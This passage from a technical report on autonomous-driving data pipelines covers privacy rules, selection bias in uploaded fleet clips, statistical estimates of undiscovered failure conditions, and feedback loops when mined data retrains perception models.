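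The rules also apply to files kept on a Chinese server. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues Formal Guidelines on Cross-Border Transfers of Automotive Data*, a transfer abroad includes letting someone outside the country access data stored inside it, so an engineer in Munich who opens a clip from Shanghai is exporting it. Images and lidar point clouds that count as mapping data need a separate approval first, and 段 and colleagues note that companies seldom export such data this way. The guidelines exempt three kinds of data needed for repairs, including the source code of software updates that a company has filed for a recall, but none of the three covers the clips that revealed the defect.

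A foreign developer therefore needs reviewers, labellers and computers in China to search Chinese recordings. If a condition is rare and occurs equally often in China and elsewhere, each team has half the clips in which to notice it. The Chinese team can probably still send a short written description, such as "steam beside a manhole on a cold night", and the other team can look for it in its own archive. But the Chinese team has to recognise the condition first.

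### Enforcement in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against individual companies for unfair or deceptive practices, and its main case on connected cars concerned General Motors and its OnStar service. The FTC alleged that GM had used a misleading sign-up process and had collected and sold precise location and driving behaviour data from millions of vehicles without proper consent. Michigan Public's *General Motors agrees to not sell driver behavior data for five years* (2026) reports that the data included how often drivers braked hard, and that data brokers could pass this information to insurers, who could charge riskier drivers more.

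Developers search for hard braking too, so the case shows why owners might not want to share that data. A driver who brakes hard because the car failed to detect a trailer could pay more for insurance.

The final order dates from 14 January 2026, according to MLex's *US FTC finalizes order settling claims that GM, OnStar sold geolocation data* (2026). It bans GM from giving location and behaviour data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. For 20 years, GM must also get express consent before it collects, uses or shares connected vehicle data, with some exceptions, and must let customers request deletion and opt out of having their location and behaviour data collected. The order binds only GM. The duties the FTC lists all protect consumers whose vehicle data GM holds, and none specifically protects people its cars film.

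### Misuse and leaks

Data also carry privacy risks after they leave the car. In April 2023, Reuters reported that, according to former Tesla employees, staff had shared customers' clips on an internal messaging system between 2019 and 2022. The clips the former employees described included a naked man approaching a car and a Tesla hitting a child on a bicycle. Some said their software could show where a clip was recorded, although Tesla had told customers that recordings stayed anonymous. Reuters could not obtain the clips.

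In December 2024, *Der Spiegel* reported that Cariad, Volkswagen's software company, had left data from about 800,000 electric cars exposed in online storage. For roughly 460,000 of them, the data included precise locations.

These cases support the regulators' preference for keeping data in the car, since strict internal rules would not have protected the owners from a badly configured server. The Tesla case is harder for a developer to guard against, because someone has to watch unexplained clips to work out what they show. The developer can still limit who watches them and remove location data before they do.

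### What blurring changes

If software blurs every readable face and plate before upload, a clip reveals much less about passers-by. China adopted a guide for checking such masking in March 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted network security standard practice guidelines*. An earlier draft of the 2021 regulation would have let companies skip getting consent from people outside the car if they blurred those people's faces or deleted the images, according to Han Kun.

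The Chinese thresholds affect only nearby objects. For a camera 1,920 pixels wide with a 60-degree view, a face 15 centimetres wide reaches the 32-pixel threshold at about 8 metres, and a plate 11 centimetres high reaches the 16-pixel threshold at about 11 metres. Doubling the resolution doubles both distances. A car at 90 km/h needs 57 metres to stop, so the frames that matter most for the backlit trailer would remain unchanged.

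Experiments on training also suggest that blurring faces reduces accuracy only slightly. Yang, Yau and colleagues blurred the faces in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and found that networks trained on the blurred version classified objects at most about one percentage point less accurately. But classifying a photograph is easier than detecting a distant pedestrian. Hukkelås and Lindseth (2023) tested detection and related tasks, including on driving images. Conventional masking of whole bodies made performance substantially worse, while replacing faces with realistic artificial ones made little difference. A developer who has to mask more than faces and plates can therefore expect a worse detector.

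Face blurring may fail most often on the clips a search is meant to find. The software must detect a face before it can blur it, and glare that hides a pedestrian from the car's detector may also hide the face from the blurring software. An offboard model could find the pedestrian and blur the face later, but by then the unblurred image has already left the car. Blurring also removes gaze direction, which can help predict whether a pedestrian will step into the road.

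### Processing on the car, deletion and opting out

The EDPB recommends processing data inside the vehicle where possible and otherwise anonymising it before upload. Federated learning keeps the recordings in the car. Each car trains a copy of the model on them and sends only the parameter changes to a server, which averages the changes from all the cars. This can reduce errors, but engineers never see the scenes, so they can't identify the triggering condition or test whether a fix for steam also works for car exhaust. Training also requires correct labels, which the car lacks when its detector has confidently missed an object.

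Short retention periods also limit the search. Suppose the million-car fleet meets a condition once per billion miles and its upload triggers catch 80 percent of the cases. The company would receive one clip about every 42 days. If it deleted clips after 30 days, it would hold at least two of them on only about one day in six, and reviewers are unlikely to recognise a pattern from one clip. A one-year archive would hold about nine. As a compromise, the company could delete the video but keep its embedding and a description of the error, so that software could link a new failure to an old one. Engineers could no longer replay the old clips, and the company would still have to show that nobody could identify a person from what it kept.

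If 30 percent of owners opt out of data collection, the remaining vehicles encounter a once-per-million-miles condition 21 times a day instead of 30. The larger concern is that owners who opt out may drive in different places or conditions from those who agree.

The developer can remove more detail from location than from other data without losing much useful information. With a random code for each place, engineers could tell whether failures come from many manholes or just one without seeing coordinates. For glare, the car could calculate the sun's height and its angle to the road before upload and send only those two numbers. The EDPB describes a similar arrangement for insurance, in which the insurer receives a score instead of the raw driving data. But calculating values in the car works only for quantities that someone thought of in advance. If the cause is a particular advertising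 screen beside the road, engineers would need the coordinates to find it.

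## Which conditions do these pipelines miss, and how many remain?

Privacy rules and owners' choices keep some clips from developers, but other steps remove many more before an engineer sees them. These steps favour some kinds of failure over others, so the clips that arrive do not represent all driving. This selection bias affects how developers rank the conditions they have found and any estimate of how many are still unknown.

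### Five filters between the road and the screen

Say a condition would make the software fail on 10,000 occasions a year, counted over all the places where a company sells its system or plans to. An engineer sees one of these failures only if the fleet drives there, the software is running, an upload trigger fires, the clip reaches the server and a reviewer opens it. The chance of being seen is the product of five chances, each measured among the failures that passed the previous steps:

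*P*(seen) = *P*(fleet) × *P*(running) × *P*(fires) × *P*(arrives) × *P*(opened)

The table uses invented numbers for a developer whose upload triggers respond only to the driver's braking and steering. It assumes that 30 percent of vehicle owners opt out.

| Filter | Steam beside a manhole | Backlit trailer in the lane | Backlit trailer on the hard shoulder |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fleet drives there | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
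| The software is running | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| An upload trigger fires | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| The clip arrives | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| A reviewer opens it | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of being seen | 0.56% | 1.12% | 0 |
| Clips seen per 10,000 failures | 56 | 112 | 0 |

Ten times as much driving over the same roads would give engineers 560 clips of steam and 1,120 of the trailer in the lane. They would still have none of the trailer on the hard shoulder, because no driver brakes for it. More driving cannot make up for a factor of zero, so the developer has to change the filter, for example by adding an upload trigger that compares radar with camera.

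A condition can end up with no examples at any step of the pipeline. Motional had no surfboards in its recordings until it drove in Santa Monica. A company that extends a traffic-jam system from 60 to 130 km/h has no recordings of the system in control at the new speeds. Reis and colleagues point to data ageing, in which new vehicle types and small electric vehicles appear on the road after a company has collected its dataset. Reviewers who search only for conditions that already have names also miss those that don't.

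The filters are also not independent. Drivers may switch off the assistance system in heavy rain, when the camera performs worst, so multiplying year-round averages would overstate the chance of seeing a rain failure.

A developer can instead send test cars where it expects trouble. Betschinske and colleagues call this approach high-yield route profiles, and they rate it as a serious threat to the validity of a risk estimate and not yet ready for use. It produces more failures per mile, but those miles don't represent customers' driving, so engineers can't estimate risk from them without knowing how much more often the test cars met each condition.

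### Weighting the clips that arrive

If engineers know each clip's chance of upload, they can correct for it. A clip with upload chance *p* stands for 1/*p* failures, so the estimated total is

*N* = Σ 1/*p*ᵢ

This is inverse probability weighting. Consider a month in which reviewers confirm 60 perception errors:

| Condition | Errors received | Chance of upload | Estimated errors on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
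| Rain | 50 | 0.5 | 100 |
| Night | 10 | 0.01 | 1,000 |

The developer received five times as many rain errors as night errors, but night errors are estimated to be ten times as common as rain errors on the road. A team that ranked conditions by clip count would work on rain first.

The night estimate is rough, since ten clips are compatible with anything from about 480 to 1,840 errors, but even the low end is far above 100. An error in the upload chance would affect the comparison more. If the true chance at night were 0.1 instead of 0.01, the night estimate would be 100 and the two conditions would tie.

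Weighting also has nothing to say about a condition whose chance of upload is zero, because there is no clip to weight.

### What random uploads cost

Engineers can't estimate the chance that a failure gets uploaded from triggered clips alone, because those clips leave out the failures that no trigger caught. They also need clips that the cars saved at random. People label the errors in the random clips and count how many also set off an upload trigger. If 50 of 100 errors in rain did, the chance that an error in rain sets off a trigger is about 0.5.

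Small chances need far more data. In the earlier takeover example, about one random half-minute clip in 4,000 showed a perception error. If that also holds at night, the cost is as follows:

| Aim | Night errors needed | Random clips | Review time at one minute per clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell a chance of 0.5 from 0.01 | 100 | 400,000 | 6,700 hours |
| Measure a chance of 0.01, from about ten clips in which an upload trigger fired | 1,000 | 4 million | 67,000 hours |

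For a fleet of a million cars, the larger sample is only four clips per car. It takes up 3 petabytes, which would cost about $60,000 a month to store at the price assumed earlier. Human review would cost much more, since it would take 67,000 hours, or over 30 years of one person's work. An offboard model could do most of the labelling, but the measurement would then miss errors that the model shares with the car.

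Random sampling can give some clips a higher chance of being saved than others. A car could save 1 in 100 half-minute clips when the driver brakes hard and 1 in 100,000 otherwise, as long as it records the chance that applied and never sets it to zero. The sample then contains more failures than an equal-chance sample using the same storage. But one error from quiet driving counts as 100,000 errors, so a single clip may make the estimated total jump.

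A random sample is also too small to contain more than a few examples of the rarest conditions. Four million half-mile clips cover 2 million miles, so they would include about two encounters with a condition that occurs once per million miles. Engineers would therefore have to assume that such a condition is as likely to be uploaded as other night errors, which may be wrong for an object the detector confidently misses.

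Random uploads also correct only for bias from the upload triggers, and they still miss roads where the fleet never drives and cars whose owners opted out. A similar check on the reviewers' choices is to open a few hundred random clips that they or the server model rejected.

### The rule of three

A condition that has never turned up may be absent or just rare. If failures occur independently at a constant rate *λ* per mile, the chance of none in *N* miles is exp(−*λN*). Setting this to 5 percent gives

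*λ* = −ln(0.05)/*N* ≈ 3/*N*

By the rule of three, a developer who sees no failures in 3 million miles can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below one per million miles. According to Betschinske and colleagues, an annex of ISO 21448 uses the same formula to set the distance that a road test must cover without the hazardous behaviour.

The best-known use of this arithmetic is *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND. The US fatality rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show that it was no worse than human drivers. To estimate its fatality rate to within 20 percent, it would have to drive until about 96 people had died, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to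 cover the first distance and 400 years to cover the second.

The distances still hold, but the time estimates are out of date. In autumn 2025, Waymo was driving two million miles a week, and at that rate 275 million miles take about 2.6 years. Tesla's supervised cars have driven more than 8.8 billion miles, but a person watches the road, so their record reflects the driver and the software together.

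The rule assumes that engineers would have noticed every failure. If they notice only a share *p*, the bound becomes 3/(*pN*). Suppose a fleet drives 30 million miles and engineers notice no case of some condition. The upper bound on that condition's rate is one per 10 million miles if *p* is 1, but one per 100,000 miles if *p* is 0.01. If *p* is zero, the absence of reports sets no bound.

The rule also assumes that the test miles cover the relevant scenarios. Betschinske and colleagues note that developers have to justify this assumption separately, for example by how they designed the routes. They add that the same calculation gives test distances too long to be feasible for higher levels of automation, whereas a draft of ISO/TS 5083 suggested that a Level 3 system needs about as much real-world test driving as a Level 2 system.

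### How often is the next finding new?

The rule of three bounds the rate of a specific event. To estimate how much is still undiscovered, engineers can check how often their findings repeat. If nearly every new failure belongs to a condition already on the list, few common conditions can be missing.

I. J. Good and Alan Turing made this idea exact while working on the German Enigma cipher, as *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) recounts. With *n* findings, of which *f*₁ belong to conditions seen exactly once, the chance that the next finding is new is about

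*P*(new) ≈ *f*₁/*n*

If a team has traced 400 failures and 60 conditions have turned up exactly once, the estimated chance that the next traced failure has a new condition is 60/400, or 15 percent. This is because, if each failure is removed from the list in turn, its condition is missing from the other 399 in 60 of the 400 cases. If no more than a few dozen conditions have turned up exactly twice, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 10 to 20 percent.

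The 15 percent is a share of future findings, and it doesn't say how many conditions are missing. They could be a hundred fairly rare ones or ten thousand very rare ones. The statistician Anne Chao published a lower bound in 1984 that also uses *f*₂, the number of conditions seen exactly twice:

missing conditions ≥ *f*₁²/(2*f*₂)

If 20 conditions have turned up twice, at least 90 are still unknown. There is no comparable upper bound, because any number of extremely rare conditions could exist without changing the counts.

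*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends the estimate from unseen conditions to conditions with too few examples. It measures the share of real use that falls in states with fewer than *τ* examples in the data. In tests on motion data from wearable sensors and on 275 hospital admissions, about 95 percent of use fell in states with fewer than five examples.

That figure depends heavily on how finely Pal and colleagues divided the states. In one of the wearable datasets, they started with 14 activities and reached 78 states by adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement. The 95 percent comes from a still finer division. They point out that merging states gives only a lower bound on what the data lack. They also calculated their results from the observed frequencies, which assign zero probability to any state that never occurred, so these results don't test the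 Good–Turing estimate.

The same holds for triggering conditions. If engineers file steam, exhaust and dust under one heading, three conditions that were each seen once count as one condition seen three times, and *f*₁ falls by three even though the cars have not improved. A team tracking the estimate over time therefore has to keep its definitions fixed.

*Forking* (2026), a study of language-model training, directly checks the estimate's accuracy, although on text. It predicted how often a passage would continue a pair of tokens (words or parts of words) in a way absent from the training data. The predictions were 87 to 89 percent of the measured share for pairs and 86 to 94 percent for sequences of three tokens. They were also too low when the test split the training text in two, so a difference between training and test text can't be the only cause. Another is probably that the formula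 assumes independent draws, whereas words in a text depend on one another.

### Comparing two searches

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in a second catch. Developers can do the same with two separate searches for conditions. If one search finds *n*₁ conditions, the other finds *n*₂ and *m* are on both lists, the estimated total is

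*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

With 60 conditions from takeovers, 80 from offboard labels and 24 in common, the estimated total is 200. The two lists together contain 116, so an estimated 84 remain undiscovered.

This capture–recapture estimate requires the searches to be independent, meaning that a condition found by one is no more likely than others to be found by the second. Cao and colleagues published counts for camera and lidar detectors that can be used to test the formula when the searches are not independent, with objects in place of conditions and a known total of 187,544. The camera detector found 46.4 percent of the objects, the lidar detector found 60.2 percent, and both found 37.8 percent. From these counts, the formula gives a total of about 139,000 objects, with about 10,000 missed by both detectors, but the detectors actually missed about 58,500. The formula understated the number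 missed by a factor of six because distant and half-hidden objects are hard for both detectors to find.

Two searches of one fleet's recordings are likely to miss the same conditions, since both depend on the same cars, owners and upload triggers. This makes the estimate of how many conditions remain too low. Stop-arm cameras on school buses are a more independent source. Inconsistent labels can make the estimate too high. If one team files a failure under "steam" and another files the same failure under "phantom obstacle in the cold", the two searches appear to overlap less than they do.

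### Failures that arrive in bunches

All three estimates assume that failures are independent, but failures on the road are often correlated. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) lists events that affect many cars at once, including blizzards, clock changes and Halloween costumes. Cars in a fleet also run the same software, so they tend to fail under the same conditions.

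Clustered findings can make a list look more complete than it is. Suppose 101 of the 400 findings come from one week's snowstorm and show the same condition, which appears in no other finding. If engineers count the storm as a single finding, they have 300 findings and 61 conditions seen once, and the estimated chance that the next finding shows a new condition rises from 15 to 20 percent.

For the same reason, a period without failures is weak evidence that few conditions remain. If a fleet drives a billion miles between April and September without a snow failure, those miles are no evidence of how well it handles snow, whatever bound the rule of three gives. Developers can partly correct for this by counting storms, places or days instead of clips.

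### Each update restarts the count

Software changes can also require testing to start again. In the road test that Betschinske and colleagues derive from ISO 21448, a single occurrence of the hazardous behaviour fails the system. Depending on how severe the behaviour could be, the developer may then have to modify the system and begin a new test. The developer can't keep driving until the results improve, because that raises the chance of passing a system that is too dangerous.

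Koopman and colleagues argue that field testing alone can rule out new bugs only if the mileage count restarts at zero after every fix, since a fix can introduce a new fault. This happened at Waymo, which traced its school bus failures to a software release. If a company drives 2 million miles a week and updates its software every four weeks, each version gets 8 million miles. Even with no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of one per 2.7 million miles, about 34 times the human fatality rate. A developer could carry over some earlier evidence by replaying old recordings through the new version, but only for situations in those recordings.

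Updates also distort the Good–Turing estimate. If engineers fix every condition the first time they see it, and the fixes work, no condition turns up twice. *f*₁ then equals *n*, and the formula gives a probability of 1 that the next finding is new, even if only one condition is left. To avoid this, the team has to keep counting encounters with a condition after the fix, not only failures, for example with the small scene classifiers described earlier.

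### Koopman's long tail

Philip Koopman raises the most influential doubt about finding and fixing conditions one by one, which is that there may be too many of them. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) compares two imaginary fleets that each drive a billion test miles and meet a dangerous surprise once per million miles. The last row adds the Good–Turing estimate, which isn't in his example.

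| | Few conditions | Many conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Number of conditions | 100 | 100,000 |
| Each occurs once per | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Surprises during the test | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Conditions seen | All, about ten times each | About 1% |
| Miles between surprises after fixing everything seen | With luck, no surprises remain | 1.01 million |
| Estimated chance that the next surprise is new | Close to 0 | 99% |

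Both fleets have the same failure rate before the fixes, so failures per mile can't be used to distinguish them. In the second, engineers fix about a thousand problems and the cars become 1 percent safer. A developer could determine which kind of fleet it has from how often its findings repeat, as the last row shows. By that measure, the team with 60 single sightings in 400 is closer to the first fleet, at least for the failures that pass its filters.

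Koopman's numbers are an illustration, and he puts a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide about the shape of the real distribution. There are still reasons to expect a long tail. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) attributes the problem to the combination of rare safety-critical events and the very many variables that describe a driving scene. *Dash2Sim* (2026) adds that each further hour of fleet driving mostly yields common scenarios, so rare ones become increasingly expensive to collect.

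Ordinary things can also appear in new combinations. Koopman's later essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* describes a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, wait for the person to cross and drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round. Training data probably contain many people, poles and stop signs, but few scenes where the relationship between them determines what the car must do.

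A rare condition does harm only if the software handles it badly. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) notes that not every rare case is difficult, even if it was absent during development. Suppose 2 percent of driving falls in thinly covered states. If the detector fails in 5 percent of scenes there and 0.1 percent elsewhere, about half of all failures occur in those states. If it fails equally often everywhere, only 2 percent do. A developer therefore can't tell from rarity alone how much of the remaining risk lies in thinly covered states, although ISO 21448 requires an estimate of it.

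### Does grouping make the tail manageable?

The usual reply to Koopman is that developers need to encounter every kind of condition, not every individual condition. For example, *Dash2Sim* describes how one roadworks site can combine rare objects, a lane layout that contradicts the map, and people who direct traffic by hand. Almost every site is unique, but roadworks as a group are common enough to study. Koopman partly agrees, accepting in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that inferring classes of unusual situations from road data will help.

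The reply looks strong when applied to his second fleet. If the 100,000 conditions fall into 50 groups of 2,000, each group occurs once per 50 million miles, and engineers see it about 20 times in a billion miles. The benefit then depends on how well a fix works on unseen conditions in the same group. If it works on 80 percent of them, the distance between surprises grows from 1 million to 5 million miles. If it works only on the recorded conditions, the distance grows to just 1.01 million miles.

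*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues, 2025), a study by Audi and a technical university in Ingolstadt, uses a neural network to sort recorded motorway scenes into a chosen number of categories. The method then adds an imaginary category with a chosen frequency and simulates drawing scenes at random until every category has turned up. Repeating the simulation many times shows how many scenes a dataset needs before a developer can be, say, 95 percent sure that it would have included a category that common.

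The amount of data needed to cover every category depends on how many categories there are. With 100 equally common categories, a dataset needs about 750 scenes for 95 percent confidence that it includes them all. With 1,000, it needs about 9,900. Using fewer categories reduces the data needed but groups more varied scenes together, a trade-off that Roßberg and colleagues examine.

Their categories would not help much with perception. The network sorts scenes by the positions and speeds of vehicles, so a backlit trailer at the end of a queue falls into the same category as any other stopped vehicle. A developer would need categories built from camera images or from the detector's errors. The calculation also assumes a frequency for the unseen category, so it can't show whether such a category exists.

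Any dataset can look complete if its scenarios are grouped coarsely enough. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) gives the extreme example of two categories, motorway and everything else, which a handful of recordings can cover fully. It distinguishes this coverage from completeness, which is the extent to which the driving data contain all the relevant details of the operational design domain. Finer groupings can produce too many scenarios to run. Shinde and colleagues cite research that found a persistent gap between the number of scenarios that are statistically required and the number that computers can run.

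Grouping therefore works only if a fix generalises to members of the group that developers have not seen. Developers could test this by fixing a group using half of its known members and measuring the error rate on the other half. The test would probably overstate how well the fix generalises, because the known members are the more common ones, but a poor result would show that it does not. A fix can fail even on a narrow, well-defined group. Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after a fix meant to prevent it.

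Koopman asks whether developers can catch enough cases that people will accept the risk from the rest. He thinks that is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all, but he gives no calculation for that estimate.

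## What happens when the mined data retrains the model that chose it?

Developers usually fix a group of conditions by retraining the perception model on clips that show it. That model often helped to choose the clips, through an uncertainty score, a classifier that reads its intermediate results, or a comparison of its output with offboard labels. Retraining therefore also changes what the search finds next. The loop has four steps:

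1. Upload triggers that depend on the current model select clips.
2. Offboard software and people label them.
3. Engineers add the clips to the training set, train a new version and test it.
4. The cars receive the new version, and its output now affects which clips they upload.

Engineers call this loop a data engine or data flywheel. Some companies use one model to choose the data and train a different one on it. According to *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025), Waymo uses a "Critic" model to flag poor driving in over 100 million autonomous miles, then trains its driving software on those cases in a simulator.

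### Errors found and fixed

In *DriveDreamer-RSI*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran such a loop for three rounds on nuScenes, using generated clips instead of fleet uploads. In each round they picked the 75 of the 150 validation scenes where a camera-based detector did worst, and noted which kinds of object it handled poorly. A language-model agent edited similar scenes from the training set, for example by inserting a motorcycle or adding rain. A video model turned the edited images into labelled clips, and they trained the detector on those clips together with the real data.

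| Training data | Generated frames per real frame | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Real data only | 0 | 39.82 |
| Every training scene regenerated | 0.94 | 41.89 |
| Loop, round 1 | 0.17 | 44.17 |
| Loop, round 3 | 0.48 | 45.98 |

The loop beat wholesale regeneration using about half as many generated frames. It also raised accuracy for bicycles, one of the rarest classes, whereas wholesale regeneration had lowered it.

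However, the loop was guided and scored on the same 150 validation scenes. The agent never edited these scenes, so none entered the training set, but each round targeted the model's weaknesses on them. The gain shows that a loop can fix errors someone has pointed out, but it is weaker evidence of improvement on other scenes.

In *Mcity Data Engine*, Bogdoll, Ananta and colleagues (2025) completed one round of mining and retraining with real images from roadside cameras in Ann Arbor, Michigan. They ran five ready-made detectors on the video and labelled 100 frames in which at least three of the five agreed on several pedestrians or cyclists. Retraining on these frames raised mean average precision by 17.45 percent and lowered recall by 2.45 percent. Weights saved at another point of the same training run raised mean average precision by 14.50 percent and recall by 12.79 percent, but lowered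 precision by 6.08 percent. Bogdoll and colleagues prefer the second set because missing a pedestrian is worse than a false detection. They compared these weights on validation images drawn from the old and new data combined, so the result has the same weakness as Yao and colleagues'.

The selection rule also favours people the detectors can already find. On labelled images, each of the five models found only 25 to 44 percent of the pedestrians and cyclists. If their misses were independent, three or more models would agree on about one person in five, so the rule would rarely select a lone pedestrian in glare.

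### Labels that repeat the model's omissions

Suppose the car's detector misses the backlit trailer, giving it a probability of 0.3, and the offboard model misses it too. The automatic label then marks the lane as empty. Training penalises the detector for any probability it assigns to an object there, so the new version may miss the trailer more confidently, giving it a probability of 0.01.

This problem is well known to researchers who train detectors on their own output. *Seg2Box* (2025), which trains a lidar detector without human-drawn boxes, warns that objects without an automatic label are treated as background and that these errors can accumulate from round to round. *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (2025) found that automatic labels on driving images were fairly accurate overall but missed small or partly hidden objects in heavy traffic.

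In *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, Jiang, Najibi and colleagues at Waymo (2022) compared a detector trained entirely on human labels with one trained partly on labels from a strong offboard system. The two did equally well on common vehicles. On large vehicles, which are rare, the detector trained only on human labels had an average precision of 60.18, compared with 43.59 for the other.

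Repeated self-training can also help. In *LOSC* (2025), which labels lidar points with the help of a vision-language model, one round of retraining on the system's own labels improved those labels by up to 2.4 points of mean intersection over union. Later rounds added less, and the method stops after three. The two findings are compatible if the labels contain different kinds of errors. A detector can learn to find trailers even when the labels miss one in ten at random, because it learns from the other nine. But if the labels miss every backlit trailer, it has no labeled examples of them to learn from, and an average over all lidar points would hardly change.

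How a model turns probabilities into labels also matters. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) studied models that learn from their own earlier outputs in image classification, visual role-labelling and language modelling. Retraining could make a model more useful while amplifying its biases, and the biases grew less when the outputs kept the proportions of the original data. If 100 pale shapes each have a 30 percent chance of being a trailer, a 50 percent cut-off labels none of them as trailers, and the next model learns that such shapes are never trailers. Labelling each shape a trailer with 30 percent probability would keep the proportion about right, but many individual labels would be wrong.

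A developer can instead set training to ignore doubtful regions or give them less weight. *Sparse3DTrack* (2026), a method for tracking objects with one camera, trains a second network to predict where the automatic labels may have missed objects, and reduces the training penalty there. This second network has the same design as the one that helps produce the labels, so it may miss the same objects.

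Generated clips can introduce the opposite error. When Yao and colleagues had their agent plan all its edits in advance, the software accepted 117 of 1,248 insertions even though the image had not changed. Each of these left a label for an object that was not there, which could train a detector to produce false detections.

### Losing ground on ordinary roads

Mined clips do not resemble average driving, and a model trained on too many of them learns the wrong proportions. Suppose 2 percent of faint upright shapes beside real roads are pedestrians and the rest are posts, but 20 percent are pedestrians in the mined clips. If an image's details are four times as likely for a pedestrian as for a post, the true odds of a pedestrian are (2/98) × 4, a probability of 7.5 percent. A detector that has learned the mined proportions computes (20/80) × 4, a probability of 50 percent, and the vehicle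 would start to brake for posts.

Incomplete labels cause another kind of loss. If developers add images that have labels only for a new class, training treats the cars and pedestrians in them as background, and the detector learns to suppress detections of both.

The usual remedy is to mix old data into each round of retraining. *DriveFoundry* (2026), a system from the carmaker Xiaomi, trains on corrected failures and a sample of earlier records, excluding any whose labels the corrections replaced. *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026) tested a similar approach on a different task. Retraining with a buffer of replayed examples raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.52 to about 0.65 on new data and from 0.64 to 0.69 on old data.

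### When the score falls silent

The training data determines what an anomaly score treats as normal until the next retraining, as Reis and colleagues point out. After engineers add 400 clips of manhole steam and retrain, steam counts as normal. A score that measures the distance to stored training examples then drops for every similar plume, whether or not the detector has learned to ignore steam. If all the clips came from one city, the vehicle may still brake for steam in another city, where the plumes look alike but the streets differ.

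Uncertainty triggers have the same problem. Once retraining lowers the trailer's probability from 0.3 to 0.01, the entropy is too low to flag the frame, and the car uploads nothing. If steam clips fall from 24 a day to two after an update, a developer cannot tell from the count alone whether the fix worked or the upload trigger stopped responding.

### Drivers adapt too

In the earlier hypothetical fleet, drivers took over after 50 of 500 perception errors. If an update halves the errors and drivers react as before, 25 such takeovers remain. Takeovers also fall to 25 if the update fixes no errors but makes the ride smoother, and drivers become less watchful and react to 5 percent of errors instead of 10. In the second case, the cars are more dangerous than before.

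Early takeovers distort the record in the same direction. Some of the Tesla owners whom Nordhoff and De Winter interviewed took over wherever they did not trust the system. If owners switch it off before a bad junction on 60 of every 100 trips, the fleet records only 40 percent of the errors the system would otherwise have made there, and its performance at the junction seems to have improved. Running the software in shadow mode after a takeover would recover some of the missing evidence. The interviews do not show how often drivers take over early, so the size of the distortion is unknown.

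### How a small difference in collection grows

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analysed a simpler loop, in which software sends police to the districts where the records show most crime. They modelled it as an urn with balls of two colours, one per district. Each day the police draw a ball, patrol the district of that colour and put the ball back. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. With *n* balls and a crime rate *λ* for each district, the chance that the next added ball belongs to district A is

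*n*_A *λ*_A / (*n*_A *λ*_A + *n*_B *λ*_B)

The result depends on where the police went before as well as on crime. If the two districts' crime rates are equal, the split of patrols settles at a random value that depends on the starting balls in the urn, and the districts never look alike in the records. If the rates are 10 and 11 percent, the second district eventually gets every patrol. In a simulation based on two areas of Oakland, the urn started with 609 and 379 balls. All patrols ended up in the first area, although its fair share was 56.7 percent.

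In a fleet version, a developer might collect 1,000 clips a round, some with glare and some with steam, and divide the next round in proportion to the errors just found. If the detector fails in 12 percent of glare clips and 10 percent of steam clips, the right number of glare clips would be 545.

| Round | Glare clips | Steam clips | Glare errors found | Steam errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
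| 1 | 550 | 450 | 66 | 45 |
| 2 | 595 | 405 | 71 | 41 |
| 3 | 638 | 362 | 77 | 36 |
| 10 | 863 | 137 | 104 | 14 |
| 20 | 975 | 25 | 117 | 2 |

The first round was almost exactly right, but by the twentieth, steam seems to have nearly vanished. The urn drifts more slowly because it also counts finds from earlier rounds. To correct the drift, Ensign and colleagues discard finds from a district more often the more police go there, which has the same effect as weighting each find by the inverse of its chance of collection. With this weighting, the first round's finds become 66/0.55 = 120 and 45/0.45 = 100, and the split stays at 545 to 455 from then on. Including crimes that residents reported reduced the drift in the model but did not remove it. For a fleet, the equivalent would be crash reports and owners' complaints.

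In the urn model, patrols don't change the crime rate, but retraining on glare clips should reduce glare errors. If the first retraining halves the glare error rate to 6 percent, the second round finds 36 glare errors and 41 steam errors, so steam gets the larger share of the third round. The loop therefore tends to correct itself when retraining fixes the errors found.

The model also assumes that police recognise every crime they encounter, which here means that the offboard labels reveal every error in the mined data. Suppose they reveal only one steam error in five. The first round then shows 66 glare errors and 9 steam errors, and glare makes up 88 percent of the second round and 98 percent of the third. The missed errors skew the mining as much in two rounds as a real difference in error rates did in twenty. Weighting the counts does not help, because it would give 120 glare errors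 and 20 steam errors.

### What the safeguards cost

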